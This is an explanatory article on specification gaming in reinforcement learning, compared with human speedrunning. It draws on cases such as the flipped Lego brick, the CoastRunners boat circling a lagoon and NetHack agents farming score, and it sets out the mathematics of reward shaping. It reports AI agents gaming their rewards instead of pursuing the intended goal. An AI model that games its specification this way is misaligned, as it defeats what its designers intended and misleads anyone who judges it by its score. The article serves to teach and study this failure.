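# Specification gaming, explained through video games and speedruns

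## What is asked for, what is wanted, and how a program learns a game

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses what its author wanted. A standard example comes from a robotics experiment at the AI company DeepMind. The researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and set it on top of a blue one. As a step towards that, they rewarded the program controlling the arm when the bottom face of the red brick was high enough above the table, which would normally mean the arm was holding the brick. The program instead turned the brick over, which was an easier way to raise its bottom face.

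Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), who ran the experiment, mention the flip only briefly in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in a list of failures they met while designing the reward. Their rule gave a reward of 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres up, because they assumed it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. They traced the flip to a wrong reference point on the brick. Neither the arm nor the learning method was at fault, since the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

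Three years later, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) used the flipped brick to illustrate a definition that later papers routinely cite. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student who gets the mark by copying the homework answers without learning the material. In this report, the stated target is the reward rule, game points, timer or written instruction that determines the program's score, together with the environment in which the program runs. The intended goal is the outcome the designer had in mind when choosing that target. The height of a brick's underside is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the intended goal.

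A solution can be surprising without gaming the specification. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played an unexpected move against the champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game. Professionals thought it might be an operator error, but it turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped brick on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The difference lies in what the designers wanted, which included winning at Go but not an upside-down brick.

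### How a program learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a physics simulation or a video game. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic loop: the agent picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent uses that observation to pick its next action. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. At each step the agent also receives a reward, a single number that is often zero.

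In the Lego task, an observation was a list of measurements: the angles and speeds of six arm joints and three finger joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. An action was nine numbers, one speed for each joint. An episode, meaning one attempt from start to reset, lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. In an arcade game, the observation is typically the picture on the screen, the actions are joystick and button presses, and the episode often ends when the player runs out of lives.

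At first, the policy acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm then gradually shifts it towards actions that led to more reward. Nobody has to show the agent a good stack or explain what a stack is for. Only the reward marks one attempt as better than another, so a mistake in the reward directly affects the behaviour the agent learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, says that the policy optimises "the reward actually implemented", whatever the designer imagined.

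The quantity that training pushes up is the return: the total reward of one playthrough, usually with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), sets how much less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the return from step t onwards as

Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, rₜ₊₂ the one after that, and so on. The closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count, and when γ is close to 0 hardly anything matters except the next reward. Most environments involve some chance, so the aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many playthroughs.

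In a game that lasts three steps, the player can run for the finish line, which gives 10 points on the third step and nothing before then, or stay put and collect a coin worth 3 points at every step. Without discounting, finishing is better, by 10 points to 9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the coins are worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, so the best policy is to ignore the finish line. With γ = 0.99, finishing is better again, by 9.80 to 8.91. The discount factor changes the best policy even though the points stay the same. It is part of the stated target, even if it looks like a technical setting, and a designer can get it wrong like any other part.

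Discounting also slightly favors speed. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The shorter of two routes to the same prize therefore earns slightly more discounted reward, even if the designer never thought about time.

When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, which would avoid the flipped brick, the agent learned nothing, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks and so never comes across the reward. They then added shaping rewards, which are rewards for partial progress. With a reward for grasping, the agent slowly learned to grasp. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the agent still got no further than grasping. From the ordinary starting position, it learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand neared the first brick and as the held brick neared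 its place on the second.

Each added reward also created a new opportunity for error. In one version the agent did not stack the bricks because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. An agent can also game a specification without optimising it well. The published reward table gives 0.25 for a lifted brick and 1 for a completed stack. If the same values applied when the arm flipped the brick, stacking would have scored higher, and the flip was simply the behaviour that trial and error reached first.

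### More than the reward

Krakovna and colleagues use the word "specification" broadly, to include the reward, the choice of training environment, and any auxiliary rewards, such as the shaping rewards in the Lego task. A flaw in any of these can lead to specification gaming.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including one in which the weak point is the environment. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent scored well, in some playthroughs by moving in a way that kept the imitation monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it fade. The aim of surviving was sound, but the trick depended on errors in the imitation, and a policy that relies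 on such errors usually fails in the real game.

In the role-playing game *Pokémon Red*, a player may need tens of thousands of actions to earn one of the rewards that matter. To encourage exploration, the programmer Peter Whidden gave his agent an auxiliary reward for every screen that looked different enough from those it had already seen. This got the agent out of the starting room and into the first town, where it stopped at a spot with rippling water, animated flowers and people walking about. Their combinations kept producing new screens, so standing there earned more reward than travelling. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

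Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the fix is to change what earns reward or to change the environment, for example by fixing a bug or enforcing a rule that everybody had taken for granted. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy, because reward and environment together define the task. The word "exploit" covers both kinds of case and means any way of gaining score or time that the designer did not intend, with or without a software bug.

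### Game scores as rewards

Games take little computing power to simulate and often run faster than real time. Their makers have also spent years adjusting points and difficulty so that human players become more skilled by chasing points. Most importantly, the software already keeps a score and updates it during play, so researchers can use it without human judges or a home-made measure like the one that failed in the Lego task. The in-game score became the standard reward for the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used research collection of Atari games.

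The weakness of this arrangement is that the makers designed the score for people, who know without being told that they should finish a race. The best-known case in the field is an agent that failed to learn this in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers accept the risk because wins can be too rare to learn from, as in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must descend to the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Software can easily detect a win, but an agent rewarded only for winning would almost never receive a reward. Researchers therefore commonly trained agents on the game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a NetHack competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

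Dharna and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When people try to win NetHack, their score is a fair sign of progress. Once training optimizes for the score itself, agents find ways to raise it that have little to do with winning. The law also applies outside specification gaming, to exam results and sales quotas for example. It doesn't explain how a particular measure will fail, which depends on the details of the target and the environment.

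Reward hacking, the narrower term, means specification gaming by a system whose stated target is a reward, though many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, treat the two terms as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with what a model learns to exploit during training, and uses a separate term, deployment-time specification gaming, for a finished model that exploits a flaw in its assigned task. The distinction is useful for language models, whose target may be a sentence in plain English with no reward attached.

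In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward. According to *SpecBench* (2026), they proved that almost no proxy meets this definition. The proof covers all possible policies, including ones that no training run would ever reach. It therefore shows that some policy can nearly always game a proxy, but not that a given agent will learn such a policy.

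### Failures that look similar

An agent can do the wrong thing without gaming its specification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, separates two sources of unwanted behaviour. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is incorrect and rewards something the designers did not want. The other source is goal misgeneralisation, in which the specification is incomplete, so that several goals fit the training data equally well, and the agent learns the wrong one.

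The usual illustration is CoinRun, a platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin for the test, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

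The border between the two is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, and by that definition a coin that always lies in the same place is a fault in the specification too. A more practical test is whether the system earns reward when it behaves oddly. The arm earns reward for flipping the brick, while the CoinRun agent earns none for running past the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults, if the designers state the goal badly and the agent then pursues a distorted version of it in new situations.

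Plain incompetence is different from skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view of the world upside down, the agent lost its skill, got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle skilfully, but it pursued the wrong goal by following the guide. It received a large negative reward, where random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1. Specification gaming also takes some skill, but it earns a good score, so a researcher who watches only the score can miss it.

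A program can do all of this without meaning to cheat. Shah, Varma and colleagues state that their definition does not require the program to represent a goal internally or to "desire" to pursue one. Specification gaming is likewise defined by behaviour, in terms of what the agent did, what it scored, and what the designer wanted.

### Speedruns

Some people deliberately play games in much this way. A speedrun is an attempt to complete a game, or a defined part of it, as fast as possible under agreed rules. Because the stated goal is a low time, the story, the scenery and most of the challenges become obstacles. Runners skip whole levels, pass through walls where the software fails to stop them, and practise the same few seconds of play repeatedly. Unlike a trained agent, they know how the designer meant the game to be played, and they agree on which exploits to allow in each category.

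## How human speedrunners take games apart

Speedrunning amounts to a long search by many people for ways to reach one stated goal, a low completion time. It took shape in the 1990s, when games began to record completion times. The shooting game Doom gave players a target time for each level and let them save an attempt as a small file of button presses, which others could download and replay. Speedrun.com, the main website for records, has more than 5.4 million runs, according to *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the hobby for AI researchers.

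Runners learn what worked from earlier recordings, so improvements accumulate. In 2004 a run of Super Mario Bros., Nintendo's 1985 platform game, drew wide attention with a time of 5 minutes 11 seconds. Andrew Gardikis finished in 4:58 in 2011 and wrote that he didn't think anyone would ever reach 4:57. Another runner had done so by June 2014, as Scully-Blaker (2014) reports in *A Practiced Practice*. The record is now 4:54.299. A runner called Niftski set it on Halloween 2026, according to the Japanese speedrunning news site まみむめRTA in *人類限界へあと0.03秒！* (2026).

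### What counts as a finish

Speedrunners can compare times only if they agree on what a run must include and when the clock runs. They call each set of these rules a category. In Any%, the most common category, the player may reach the ending by any route, even one that skips most of the game. A 100% run must also complete most of the optional objectives, which in Super Metroid means collecting every item. "No out of bounds" categories forbid runners to leave the area the designers meant them to play in, so they can't walk behind the scenery to the exit. Glitchless categories ban all glitches, which requires someone to decide what counts as a glitch. Any player can propose a category, but it usually becomes official only when several people want to compete in it.

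When the clock starts and stops matters because nothing outside that period counts towards a speedrunner's time. Scully-Blaker defines a run as lasting from the first necessary button press to the last. In Super Mario Bros., the last necessary press is a jump towards an axe that drops the villain, Bowser, into a pit. The run is therefore over before Mario meets the princess, even though meeting her is the point of the story.

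In Super Mario 64, a run starts when the player switches on or resets the console. Recordings do not always show that moment, so the moderators now time runs from the first frame of the game's logo, which counts as 1.33 seconds into the run. According to their announcement, *New timing rules for N64*, this also treats starts from the reset button and the power switch equally.

Communities also choose whether to time runs in real time or by the game's own timer. In one run of Pokémon Yellow, the player rewrote the game's memory so that the hero left his house and arrived directly in the Hall of Fame. He owned no Pokémon, and the game's timer stood at 0:00, so a leaderboard that relied on that timer could not rank two such runs. Even the settings menu can be part of the environment, as in Resident Evil 7, where runners open it several times to change the frame rate limit.

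### Super Mario 64 under five rules

Super Mario 64 has 120 stars and a castle whose doors open only when the player has 8, 30, 50 or 70 of them. A player who opens every door as intended needs 70 stars to reach the final Bowser fight. Runners compete in five main categories, named after the number of stars they collect. The newsletter article *Five out of Five Marios* (The Gold Split, 2024) describes how one player, Suigi, came to hold all five records in November 2024. He still held them in July 2026, when he lowered the 16-star record (GamesRadar+, *Super Mario 64 speedrunning sees its "first 16 star world record in over 3 years"*, 2026).

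| Stars | Rule on shortcuts | What remains of the intended game | Suigi's time, and when he set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | No restrictions | Every star, but not the order in which the doors open | 1:35:28 (November 2024) |
| 70 | No way round any door or star requirement | The planned route through the castle, with the fewest stars that open every door | 46:26 (November 2024; he has since beaten it) |
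| 16 | Only the MIPS clip may skip the 30-star door | Sixteen stars and the Bowser levels | 14:32 (July 2026) |
| 1 | The side backwards long jump may skip the 30-star door | One star and the Bowser levels | 6:57.58 (April 2023) |
| 0 | No restrictions | The Bowser levels | 6:16.60 (October 2023) |

The backwards long jump is a glitch in which Mario leaps backwards repeatedly until he is moving fast enough to pass through a door. The side version is harder. In the MIPS clip, the runner picks up a rabbit named MIPS and uses it to slip through the door.

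The zero-star record is about a fifteenth as long as the 120-star record. Going from one star to none saves 41 seconds but requires a much more complicated set-up for the same glitch.

The 120-star category includes the most content, but the rules in Ukikipedia's *RTA Guide/120 Star*, a page on the game's speedrunning wiki, allow every method of getting past a door early. The 70-star category leaves out 50 stars but bans door skips to preserve the designers' order of play. One runner explained in the speedrun.com thread *Question about category rules* that with backwards long jumps, "the entirety of upstairs becomes unnecessary". Another runner in the thread found the ban arbitrary because some smaller glitches remain legal.

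### Runs composed one frame at a time

In a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), a person chooses the button presses frame by frame and software replays them, so reaction time and nerves don't matter. A frame is one picture on the screen, and Super Mario Bros. shows about 60 a second. The person usually works on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and can save the game just before a difficult moment and retry it as often as necessary.

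This way of working exposes exploits that ordinary play misses, because many bugs appear only when the character stands on one exact pixel during one exact frame. A TAS author can test a wall from every pixel and on every frame while watching the values in the game's memory. Glitch hunters, who may never attempt a record, also borrow tricks that broke other games, since games often share parts of their code.

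Even so, the search can take decades. In Super Mario 64, the door to the castle basement is initially underwater in a moat, and a player who could open it there could skip the first fight with Bowser. Players tried from the beginning. One TAS author said that nothing in the game was left to improve "apart from opening the door in the moat, which is impossible", in a chat reproduced on TASVideos, the main archive of such runs. A TAS opened the door in 2016, 20 years after the game's American release.

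Human runners then learn to perform some of the tricks found with tools. Players thought a zero-star run of Super Mario 64 was possible only with tools until FunilaSM64 completed one by hand in 2011. FunilaSM64 paused the game repeatedly until Mario's animation reached the right frame. In Super Mario Bros., runners compare their times with a tool-assisted time of 4:54.265, and Niftski's record is two frames slower. The game checks only at intervals whether the player has completed a level, which sets a minimum time for every level but the last. According to GamesRadar+'s *The "greatest speedrun accomplishment of all time" is in sight* (2026), runners have perfected each part of the game separately and now have to do it all in one attempt.

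Cook and colleagues call a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) the theoretical best case for a human, since anyone could save a faster human run as the new TAS. It is the best only by definition, and a faster run may still exist, because people find these routes by hand rather than with an algorithm that searches every possibility.

### Forty years to find one exploit

The most powerful exploits let the player reprogram the game. A console's processor runs instructions stored in memory and tracks the address of the next one. If a bug sends it to an address that holds other data, such as enemy positions or button presses, it runs those numbers as instructions. In arbitrary code execution (ACE), the player arranges these numbers so that the processor runs code of the player's choosing.

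Runners had achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) in several Mario games, but not in the original Super Mario Bros. Nobody had ruled it out either, the glitch hunter -7 wrote in *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, even though the game is small and glitch hunters had a complete listing of its program. The best lead at the time relied on preparing the console's memory before the game started, for example by swapping cartridges with the power on, which runners might well have rejected.

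The breakthrough began with an accidental crash in the final level of The Lost Levels, the Japanese sequel built on the same program. A casual player known as Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip of the crash on 13 March 2025. It attracted little notice until speedrunners came across it about two weeks later, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* (2025).

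They soon found the cause. The program has a short list of slots for enemies, and Bowser and the long rotating bars of fire take up two slots each. If only one slot is free, the routine that looks for the second searches past the end of the list and through memory until it finds a zero, which it overwrites. By 1 April, runners had turned the crash into a TAS that jumped to the ending. In their notes, *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that the original game has the same faulty routine, but none of its levels have the enemies in the right arrangement to trigger it.

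One of the team, threecreepio, decided to check, and expected to confirm that it was impossible. The version to try was the one for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loaded games from disks. An error that freezes the cartridge game does not freeze this one. Its "Minus World", a glitched area outside the normal levels, also reads part of the game's program as if it were a list of enemies, and so contains a great many Bowsers. The difficulty was that the area is underwater, where Mario cannot stomp on enemies and they do not turn round when they collide. From April to October threecreepio tried every combination of enemies that the game would produce, and nothing worked. On Christmas Day 2025 four of the researchers set up a dedicated chat, and with others who joined them they eventually put together this sequence:

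1. The player finishes the game once. From then on, walking enemies called Goombas become Buzzy Beetles, which turn to face the player when they land. The player can therefore lead a beetle over to Bowser, where it takes up the one slot that had to be full.
2. A Bowser appears with only one slot free, and the overflow fills some unused bytes of memory. The next Bowser overwrites the byte that records what Mario is doing, such as jumping or climbing. The new value lies outside the range the program expects, and the processor jumps to addresses that belong to the graphics chip and hold no program at all.
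3. What the processor reads there depends on the height of a nearby squid, a Blooper. By steering the squid, the player chooses a single instruction.
4. One team member found about 20 instructions that would write something to a useful place, and threecreepio checked what each would change. Most were useless. Another member noticed that playing as Luigi, Mario's brother, would shift some of the changes by one byte. One of these shifted changes altered the routine that moves power-ups.
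5. The player enters a later level and releases a mushroom from a block. When the mushroom has finished rising, the altered routine leaves an extra number among the processor's return addresses. The processor goes back to the wrong place and ends up running the player's button presses as instructions, which can call up the ending.

Step 4 is another reason the trick needs the Disk System. The add-on copies the game from disk into memory that a program can overwrite, whereas the program on a cartridge is read-only. Even on the right machine, success is partly luck, because the processor and graphics chip start up in one of four alignments at random, and the same button presses can have different results. Kosmic, a leading runner of the game, got the sequence to work on an original console at least three times. Consoles with an early version of the graphics chip cannot run it.

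The team made the result public in April 2026. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* (2026) puts the shortest version at about 5 minutes 15 seconds, some 20 seconds slower than finishing the game normally. Kosmic told Polygon that the point was "the achievement of making it possible and solving it" (quoted in Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible*, 2026). An optimiser that kept only faster times would have discarded this exploit. The people who found it were curious about the game as well as keen on records, so speedrunners search more broadly than the goal of a faster time suggests.

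The case also shows how long an exploit can go undiscovered in a specification. Thousands of hours of play and a full listing of the code had not revealed this one, partly because it depends on more than the code. It also relies on a glitched area that reads program code as enemies and on the timing of a graphics chip, both of which belong to the environment in which the game runs. The runners who wrote in 2025 that no level would allow the exploit knew the game about as well as anyone. Experts' failure to find an exploit is some evidence that a game is sound, but well short of proof.

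### Rules in the code and rules in the design

Scully-Blaker explains what speedrunners do by distinguishing a game's implicit rules from its explicit rules. Implicit rules are what an ordinary player assumes from how the game's world looks and behaves, such as that nobody can walk through a closed door. Explicit rules are what the code enforces. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero, Link, usually can't pass through doors. But a well-timed sideways hop in the Temple of Time pushes him slightly into the wall, and from there he can jump through the Door of Time and skip the first three dungeons. Scully-Blaker argues that this isn't cheating by the explicit rules, because a player cannot break a rule that the code enforces.

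Scully-Blaker distinguishes finesse runs, which leave the implicit rules largely intact, from deconstructive runs, which use glitches to break up the planned sequence. Gardikis's Super Mario Bros. run is a finesse run, and FunilaSM64's zero-star run is a deconstructive one. For trained agents, the implicit rules are part of the intended goal, and the explicit rules are part of the environment. The robot arm that flipped its brick also followed every rule its simulator enforced.

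Ricksand (2021), in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, finds the distinction too loose to settle what a glitchless run may include. It is hard to say who the ordinary player is or what that player assumes, and Ocarina of Time itself has a dungeon full of solid-looking walls that the player must walk through. Cheat codes are part of the game's code, so the explicit rules permit them, yet speedrunners ban them. Other tricks fit neither type of run because they use features that work exactly as the programmers intended but were not designed for getting around. Runners let Link die because the game then returns him to a convenient spot, and they run across lava and accept the damage because the safe path is slower.

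These objections are reasons not to use the distinction as a rulebook. It works better as a description, because code does enforce much less than a design implies, and runners look for exploits in that gap.

### New categories and patches

No definition of a glitch settles every case, so runners decide the rules themselves. Ocarina of Time runners voted on their glitchless rules, which include a list of particular tricks that are allowed or banned. Ricksand compares this with conventionalism, the view in the philosophy of sport that the rules of a game are partly whatever its players agree on. But the agreement can change, so the same run might set a record one year and be invalid the next.

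When an exploit removes what runners valued in a game, they usually give it its own category and keep the old one. The crash trick in The Lost Levels was a less obvious case, because it works only in the last level and saves perhaps 10 to 15 seconds. A judge at TASVideos first said the new run would replace the existing record, but other members objected, and after a discussion the staff accepted it as a separate goal. They reasoned that a skip can be major because of what it does to a game, even if it saves little time. Kotaku expected ACE to get its own category in the original game too, if anyone ever makes it fast enough to matter. The software doesn't stop runners from using a banned trick, so moderators have to reject those runs.

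Developers can change a game to remove exploits, but they sometimes choose to keep them. When players of the online game EverQuest II found a way to duplicate money, the developers removed large amounts of it to control inflation. Players of the shooter Tribes discovered they could slide downhill at great speed, and later games in the series supported the technique. Glitches that help speedrunners often harm no one else, so studios have little reason to remove them. Some studios build in timers for speedrunners or invite them to test games. When a patch removes a useful glitch, runners can keep using an older version, and many leaderboards specify which version to use.

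Speedrunners therefore search much as a trained agent does, but they choose their target openly. Someone who jumps through the Door of Time knows about the three dungeons and has chosen a low time over playing them. Anyone can see from the category's name and the recording what the runner was trying to do, and nobody mistakes the result for an ordinary playthrough. When researchers ask an AI agent for a speedrun, someone still has to tell it which shortcuts count. Runners can also change their target when it no longer suits them, as when they kept running the 70-star category after the zero-star run had made 70 stars unnecessary.

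## CoastRunners, where the agent never finishes the race

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let a program use a computer roughly as a person does. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), an agent took the screen's pixels as input and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. One of the games OpenAI used for training was the boat race CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

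OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on that score. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

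The human players were presumably trying to win a race, while the agent was trained only to score points, so the 20 percent doesn't measure how well the agent drove. A person who knew about the lagoon and cared only about the score might have matched the agent.

### How good the evidence is

The post omits most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment, including the learning algorithm, the discount factor, the length of training and the number of runs. Readers also can't tell whether every run ended in the lagoon or only one did, or how many people the human average is based on.

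It is also unclear whether the agent first learned from human play. The developer blog of Kongregate, a games website, describes a method in which Universe agents first learned to imitate recordings of human players and combined this with trial and error. If the CoastRunners agent began that way, it raced at first and learned to leave the course later in training. Clark and Amodei list learning from demonstrations as a possible remedy, which suggests that this agent had no demonstrations, but they don't confirm this.

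OpenAI admits in *Retro Contest*, which announced a competition on Universe's successor, that it could not get good results from Universe. The games ran only in real time, and the software that detected the state of play from the screen was often unreliable, so the exact figure of 20 percent deserves some caution. The case is famous, but the blog post is the only report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, which classifies the case as a failure of specification.

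The circling is easier to trust than the figure, because a clip shows it and other researchers have produced the same failure in a simpler game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat race on a small grid. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction the arrow points. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for clockwise progress around the track within 100 steps. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race as intended.

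In this version, stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns exactly as much reward as sailing round the track. The agents ended up stepping back and forth. The reward doesn't favour a lap, and an agent that moves at random is probably more likely to discover this behaviour. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that this is a less valid way to earn the reward, which it could not learn from the reward alone. Krakovna and colleagues add that for researchers who only want to test a learning algorithm, such a result is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve its objective.

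### When circling pays better than finishing

The discounting introduced earlier is enough to work out when an agent should circle and when it should race. Suppose that the only reward is a prize of R points for finishing, and that it arrives after a delay of T steps. At the start, the prize is worth

γᵀ · R

The agent can raise this value only by finishing sooner, so the best policy is the fastest route the game allows, which is also what a speedrunner looks for. At γ = 0.99, cutting the race from 300 steps to 250 raises the value of the prize from 0.049R to 0.081R, an increase of about 65 percent.

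The agent will even take risks like a speedrunner. Suppose a trick gets the boat to the finish in 200 steps half the time and in 400 steps otherwise. It averages 300 steps, the same as a safe route, but it is worth 0.076R compared with 0.049R for the safe route, because finishing 100 steps early adds more value than finishing 100 steps late takes away.

Now suppose the reward comes from a target that pays r points every k steps and always reappears. An agent that circles for ever collects

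r·γᵏ + r·γ²ᵏ + r·γ³ᵏ + … = r·γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

The sum is finite because each term is smaller than the one before it by the same factor, γᵏ. Circling beats finishing whenever

r·γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ) > γᵀ · R

OpenAI did not publish the values for CoastRunners, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the target gives 1 point every 50 steps, and the finish is 300 steps away and gives R points. Since γ⁵⁰ is about 0.605, circling forever is worth 0.605 / 0.395, or about 1.53 points, while finishing is worth about 0.049R. The agent therefore circles unless R is more than about 31 points, even though the boat could hit only six targets in the time it takes to finish.

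A designer might try to solve this by raising the discount factor, so that the distant prize counts for more. In this example, that works only up to a point:

| Discount factor γ | Value of circling for ever | Value of finishing | Prize needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.0023R | about 246 |
| 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.049R | about 31 |
| 0.996 | 4.51 | 0.30R | about 15 |
| 0.999 | 19.5 | 0.74R | about 26 |
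| 0.9999 | 199 | 0.97R | about 206 |

Raising the discount factor above roughly 0.996 makes finishing the race less attractive compared with returning to the lagoon, because it also raises the value of later visits there. If the prize for finishing is 10 points, the boat won't finish at any discount factor.

The example also has no targets on the course, whereas CoastRunners has them along the route. If a racing boat also hit a target every 50 steps, it would reach the finish with as many points as the circling boat had by then. The prize would then only need to exceed what the circling boat could still earn after that, which is 1.53 points. The outcome therefore depends on how much faster points come in the lagoon than on the course, and on how long the circling can continue. A time limit on each episode would cap the loop, but it would not help if the lagoon gave more points than the course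 from the start.

The same learning algorithm produces a boat that rushes to the finish line when the reward is there, and one that never finishes when the reward is in the lagoon.

### Paying for progress

Rewarding the agent only for finishing would remove the incentive to circle, but the agent might then learn nothing, as in the Lego experiment. Designers add shaping rewards to avoid this problem. Krakovna and colleagues count the points for hitting targets as shaping rewards. These points were meant to lead the boat along the course, but they made going in circles the best policy instead.

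*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) had reported the same behaviour 18 years earlier, in an agent trained to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward for coming 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal, then went the same distance back without losing any.

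*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right between positions. A move to the right now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. A bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

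One possible repair is to give each bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards generated by large language models, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route is best. In the invented boat race, suppose the lagoon target gives 1 point once, at step 50, and that fetching it delays the finish from step 300 to step 340. At γ = 0.99, the detour adds 0.605 discounted points and reduces the discounted value of the finishing prize R by about 0.016R. The boat will therefore take the detour and finish 40 steps later if the prize is below about 37 points.

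### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem altogether. The designer assigns a number, the potential Φ (phi), to every state of the game. A state is the complete situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every boat. The potential would normally be higher for states closer to the goal, though the theorem does not require this. When the agent moves from a state s to the next state s′, it receives the bonus

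F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus never changes which policies are best.

The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. For a path of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. On a longer path, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel in the same way. In a game that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). In a game that never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero as long as the potential stays within fixed bounds. In both cases the total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts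 by the same amount and their order stays the same.

In Klassen's example, the four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3 points. The round trip that used to gain 1 point now loses 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result. Individual steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, but the theorem ensures only that an agent cannot raise its total by looping.

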